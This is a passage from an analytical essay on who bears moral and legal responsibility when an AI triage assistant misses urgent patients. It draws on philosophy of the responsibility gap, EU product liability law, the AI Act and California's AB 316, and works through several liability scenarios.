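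In the triage case, a proportional rule for the missing audit would give each of the 44 patients from days 6 to 60 €75,000, or €3.3 million in total, which equals the avoidable harm. With the smaller fault, 18 patients would receive about €44,000 each, roughly €800,000 in total, instead of nothing. The hospital group would pay the right total whether or not it had kept a log, so it would not benefit from losing the log. But the patients whom an audit would have saved would receive too little for a lifetime of care, and the others would receive money for an injury that no audit would have prevented.

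## Dividing responsibility among several parties

The patients in the triage case could claim against the hospital group, the software firm or the lab, and each of the three would probably blame the other two. An influential argument in philosophy implies that perhaps none of them is responsible, because nobody is responsible for the harm that some machines cause.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that a person is responsible only for what she can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine gets this control from its manual, which describes what the machine will do. A user who burns down her house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user could have expected it.

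Matthias argues that learning machines don't fit this picture:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she could predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it will do.
3. People will keep using such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same jobs.
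4. Some harms will therefore occur for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias imagines a lift that learns from an office tower's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the manufacturer could not have removed them all. Matthias adds that an autonomous program may operate out of its creator's sight, and the creator may hear about a fault only much later.

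This argument only partly applies to the triage assistant. The model doesn't learn from its callers; it changed because people at the lab replaced it, and they could have compared the two versions first. But nobody at the lab could have predicted what the new version would tell the woman with the tight chest.

Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical predictions don't settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out errors. This seems wrong for the triage case. The firm can't foresee which callers the assistant will miss, but it can know that the normal number is about 10 in 1,000 and check whether it has risen. A company that can control its error rate can reasonably be held responsible for that rate.

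Yao reports a similar reply from legal scholars, who argue that AI misbehaviour is foreseeable in general, even if specific instances are not. Yao accepts that this argument could help establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that people can be responsible for harm they could not control when it happened. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure, but she knew the risk when she decided to drive, so most people would hold her responsible. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. It concedes that there may be nobody to hold responsible if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

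### Tracing blame back to the choice not to look

Philosophers call this reply "tracing" because it traces responsibility back to an earlier moment when the person still had control. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink.

Responsibility for harm done in ignorance can also be traced to an earlier act or omission. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes John, who presses what he thinks is a light switch in a fitness centre. It starts a treadmill, and a woman standing on it falls and breaks her arm. John didn't know what the button did, but he might have thrown away the instructions unread when he was hired. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves someone ignorant of what they later need to know.

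Deciding not to monitor is also a benighting act. On day 40, the hospital group's managers didn't know that the assistant was missing 40 urgent calls a day, but only because they had never arranged for anyone to check. They can't claim that AI is too mysterious for them to have known where to look. According to *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025), people already know that these systems invent facts and struggle with unfamiliar data, so they have a duty to monitor for such failures.

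The tracing reply fails if monitoring would not have detected the fault, as when an update raises the misses only from 10 a day to 11. A hospital group that never audited was careless, but an audit would not have revealed this fault for months, so its carelessness doesn't make it to blame for the injuries before then.

Tracing a person's responsibility for a harm back to an earlier choice also requires that they could have foreseen the harm when they made that choice. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe (2011) discusses an example from the philosopher Manuel Vargas. At 15, Jeff trains himself to be rude because he thinks girls like it. As a middle-aged manager, he is cruel when he dismisses long-serving employees. He seems responsible for that, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen it. Vargas concludes that tracing explains far fewer cases than philosophers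 had assumed, but Timpe thinks the problem is much smaller.

Much depends on how specific the foresight must be. Some philosophers require the person to have foreseen the particular kind of harm, while others think it is enough to foresee that somebody might get hurt. The hospital's managers meet both standards, because the obvious danger of a triage assistant is that it will miss an emergency. A lab that decides not to study how its customers use its model meets only the looser standard, unless it knows that some of them are hospitals.

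A harder objection is that perhaps nobody made a choice, because each of the three organisations may have assumed that another was checking. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that a benighting act (one that leads to the person's own later ignorance) is blameworthy only if the person knew at the time that it was wrong. On that view, a manager is blameless unless they thought about an audit and knowingly neglected it. Critics reply that people could then escape blame by not thinking about what they ought to do. Negligence law avoids this problem because it compares the managers with a reasonable person, who would have thought about an audit.

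Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, considers harms that are nobody's fault. He imagines a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to shrug and drive on. Kiener argues that anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against must answer to the victims, by explaining what happened and sometimes by apologising. If the lorry drives itself, its engineers, testers, interface designers and users might all owe such an answer. He therefore thinks AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few.

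This is close to responsibility in the sense used here of having to answer for what happened. It would give the patients harmed by the almost undetectable fault an explanation but not compensation.

### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to say who should answer for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this problem "many hands" in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) and listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) applies the same four barriers to machine learning.

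All four could appear in the triage case. The lab might tell the patients that every model makes mistakes, a receptionist might say the computer decided, and the software firm might point to its terms of service. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on AI, describes companies using disclaimers and design choices to shift blame onto other firms, users or the AI itself.

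Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap is really a problem of many hands and collective action. That seems right for the triage case, where every cause can be traced to an identifiable organisation. It also fits the case in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built its security exercises left test machines connected to the internet.

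The Cambridge chapter illustrates the problem of many hands with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and nobody checked that he had closed them. The captain had no light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and by custom he assumed they were unless somebody told him otherwise. Several people were responsible, so there was no responsibility gap, but an investigator still had to work out how much each contributed. In the triage case, the lab, the firm and the hospital group likewise assumed that nothing was wrong because nobody had reported a problem.

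*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that companies and bureaucracies produced responsibility gaps without any AI. It distinguishes a gap in blame from a gap in "active responsibility", which occurs when the people who design or use a system aren't aware of their duty to prevent harm or aren't motivated to meet it. The triage case has the second gap from its first day, although a court could still find someone to blame on day 60.

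### Blame for the nearest person

People can also find a culprit too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the human operator closest to an accident takes the blame, even if the operator had little control over what the machine did. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

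The fatal crash of Uber's self-driving car in Arizona is a possible example. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge the company. The driver was streaming a television show, so she was at least partly to blame, but Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one and disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking.

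In the triage case, the nearest person could be a nurse whom the hospital group asks to review 50 calls every Friday on top of her usual work. Suppose she skips three Fridays because the ward is full. Her name is on the rota, so she is easy to blame. But she didn't choose the assistant, has no power to switch it off and got no time for the reviews.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes assigning a named person to every consequential decision about AI. This could make the problem worse if hospitals did it badly, but the paper's conditions guard against that. The person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and naming them isn't meant to make one individual answer for a whole institution's failure. For the triage assistant, the named person should therefore be the manager who can return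 the calls to receptionists. The paper adds that a record of who decided is "decoration" if it can't lead to a correction or a penalty.

### Paying the patient before dividing the bill

A court doesn't have to settle these moral shares before it compensates a patient. Under Article 12 of the European Union's new product liability directive, parties liable for the same damage can be liable "jointly and severally", so the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them. Whoever pays can then seek a contribution from the others, known as recourse, under Article 14 and national law.

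Suppose the lab and the software firm both owe compensation for the 36 injuries that the update caused. At €100,000 per injury, the total is €3.6 million, of which a court would assign 60% to the lab and 40% to the firm. If the firm goes bankrupt, the patients can still collect everything from the lab, which can't recover the firm's €1.44 million share. If each party owed only its own share, the patients would lose that money instead.

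American law varies by state. In a California negligence case, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering, but any of them may have to pay all the medical bills and lost earnings.

Under Article 13, a maker's liability isn't reduced when a third party also contributed to the harm. The software firm therefore owes a patient just as much even if the hospital group failed to audit. A court can reduce the amount if the injured person was also at fault, so the firm might argue that a woman with chest pain should have called an ambulance. That argument would be weak because she phoned the hospital and the assistant told her she could wait.

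Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract to give up recourse against that company, and the waiver is binding. In the triage case, however, the supplier is a large lab and the manufacturer is a small firm. The directive doesn't specify whether a large lab can obtain the same waiver, and leaves recourse to national law.

### What a contract can and cannot shift

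A contract can assign monitoring to one party, for example by requiring the hospital group to audit 200 calls a day. It can also limit what the parties owe each other. Software suppliers often cap their liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous year. If the lab charges the firm 5 cents a call, a year's fees for 1,000 calls a day come to about €18,000. Under such a cap, the firm could recover at most about €18,000 of the €3.6 million from the lab, however careless the lab had been. National rules on unfair terms might invalidate the cap.

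None of this binds the patients, as Article 15 of the directive confirms. In England, too, a business can't use a contract or a notice to exclude liability for death or injury that its own negligence causes.

In a negligence claim, a contract can still affect a patient indirectly. If the firm hired a competent hospital group to audit the calls and received weekly results, it could cite the arrangement as evidence of reasonable care. That argument gets weaker if the results stop arriving and the firm doesn't ask why. It doesn't help under strict liability, where the firm's care is irrelevant.

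### Becoming the provider

A party can also acquire a maker's duties through its own actions. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems begin to apply, from December 2027, Article 25 will treat a company as the provider of a system in three situations:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
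3. It changes the purpose of another system, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A hospital group that uses a software firm's AI assistant could become a provider without writing any code. If it put its own name on the assistant, it would become the provider, although it could agree by contract that the software firm would keep the provider's duties. If a manager instead used an ordinary office chatbot to sort emergency calls, the hospital group would have to log, test and monitor that chatbot as its provider.

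The original provider must then hand over information and give technical help, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An original provider whose terms forbid medical triage therefore does not have that duty, and a hospital that uses the system for triage anyway takes on the provider's duties with less help in meeting them.

The product liability directive has a similar rule. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer, but isn't liable for defects in parts the modification didn't affect.

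### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is the defence that most resembles Matthias's argument, and barring it stops defendants from blaming the computer, the third of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability. Yao cites the law as evidence that legislators reject the idea that people stop being accountable when a machine acts independently.

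AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In a Californian version of the triage case, the lab couldn't argue that the model chose its own ratings, but it could argue that it had no reason to expect a hospital to use its model for triage, or that the firm should have retested. Matthias's second step therefore becomes an ordinary dispute about what the lab could foresee. The law also doesn't create a duty to monitor or specify how a jury should divide the damages.

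In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks ordinary tort law can handle most of these disputes with a few changes. He compares AI cases with medical malpractice, where courts have long had to decide whether better treatment would have saved a patient. He also suggests that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law holds companies strictly liable for manufacturing defects, so the patient wouldn't have to prove that the lab was careless.

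### When the developer cannot see

The developer of an open-weight model most closely fits Matthias's description of a creator who cannot see what the machine does. The tracing reply is that the developer chose this when it published the parameters. But unlike John, who threw away the only instructions he had, the developer gave everyone else the means to inspect the model. The software firm would have every transcript and could test the model as often as it liked, so most of the responsibility for monitoring passes to the firm. The developer still has to test the model before release, publish known weaknesses and read the reports it receives.

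This reasoning is weaker if the people who download the model are unlikely to check it. A developer that knows thousands of volunteers and small charities will run its model has less reason to assume that somebody is checking it.

The EU's directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model would normally be exempt. A company that gives a model away to attract customers for its paid services probably wouldn't be, because supply can be commercial even if it is free. Some open-weight licences restrict how people may use the model, so those models may not count as open-source.

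If the directive does cover the developer, the date of the fault matters. A downloaded model doesn't change by itself, so a fault in its parameters existed on the day of release unless the firm introduced it by retraining the model. If the firm did, the developer has a good defence. In either case the firm is liable to the patients as the manufacturer of the whole product, even for a component whose own maker is exempt.

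Sometimes nobody can find the person running the system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that keep operating after their owner has died, or whose owner hides behind anonymous shell companies, and suggests developing ways to hold the AI itself accountable. One interviewee in *No One to Blame* was sceptical of punishing something that nobody can rehabilitate. A state could still shut such an agent down or seize its funds to pay victims without anyone having to think the agent deserved it.

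When a product's maker is unknown or outside the EU, the directive lets an injured person ask the distributor to identify a liable company in the EU or the distributor's own supplier. A distributor that identifies neither within a month is itself liable.

### Four versions of the triage case

Suppose the assistant reaches the market in an EU country in 2027, so the directive applies. Claims against the hospital group depend on national law and cover only the 33 injuries that an audit would have prevented. The table assumes that a careful hospital would have done the audit.

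| What happened | Patients can claim from | Who probably bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The lab replaced the model without notice | Firm and probably lab for 36 injuries, hospital group for 33 | Lab, unless its contract protects it |
| The lab gave notice, and the firm didn't retest | Firm for 36, hospital group for 33, lab doubtful | Firm |
| The firm retested, but the hospital group had dropped an agreed audit | Firm for 36, hospital group for 33, lab possibly | Hospital group |
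| The model was open-weight, and the firm installed the new version untested | Firm for 36, hospital group for 33, lab only if it supplied the model commercially and the model was defective | Firm |

If the lab gave no notice, it skipped a precaution that takes almost no effort and that only it could have taken. The lab would reply that the firm wouldn't have retested anyway, and a court could check that by looking at what the firm did after earlier updates that the lab had announced. The firm could also have asked for a dated version of the model, or charted its ratings and noticed the drop within days, so it should probably bear some of the liability, but less than the lab. However, if the contract caps the lab's liability at €18,000, the firm will pay nearly everything unless the patients sue the lab directly.

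If the lab gave notice, the firm's failure to retest explains all 36 injuries. In a retest on 1,000 stored calls that nurses had already rated, the old version would miss about 10 urgent callers and the new one about 40, so the new version would almost certainly exceed the limit of 15. The lab can reasonably argue that its model wasn't defective, since it never promised a rate for triage and a product isn't defective merely because the previous version was better. The hospital group may still owe something to the patients from days 6 to 60 because it never audited. But the firm broke a specific promise, so the hospital group could expect to recover from the firm most of what it paid.

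Responsibility is most evenly contested when the hospital group drops the audit. Suppose the firm did retest, but on typed transcripts of stored calls, and the new version goes wrong only with live speech. The hospital group had agreed to audit 200 calls a day but stopped, to save €24,000 over the 60 days. The patients can still claim all €3.6 million from the firm, because Article 13 prevents the hospital's omission from reducing what the firm owes. The firm would then pursue the hospital group for the €3.3 million in damages that an audit would have prevented. It would have to rely on the contract and national law, because the right of recourse in Article 14 covers only parties liable under the directive.

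The hospital group would argue that the firm must have noticed when the audit results stopped coming, and that a chart of urgent ratings would have shown the fault anyway. A court could therefore reasonably make the firm pay part of the €3.3 million. Within the hospital, the manager who cancelled the audit should be held responsible, not the nurses who would have done it.

The three injuries that no audit would have prevented come closest to Matthias's responsibility gap, because the firm ran a sensible test and perhaps nobody was careless before day 6. The firm still pays the €300,000, since strict liability doesn't require fault.

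With an open-weight model, the new version reaches the callers only because the firm downloads and installs it, so the firm can't complain about a lack of notice. The firm also holds every record it needs for monitoring. The lab would share the blame only if it had known of the fault, for example from other users' complaints, and published nothing.

The patients' main worry in this version is that a small firm may be unable to pay €3.6 million. If it goes bankrupt without insurance and a university released the model, the patients from days 6 to 60 can still claim against the hospital group for failing to audit, but a patient who phoned on day 3 can't. Everyone would agree that the firm was responsible for her injury, but she would receive nothing unless her country had set up a compensation scheme, which the directive permits but doesn't require.
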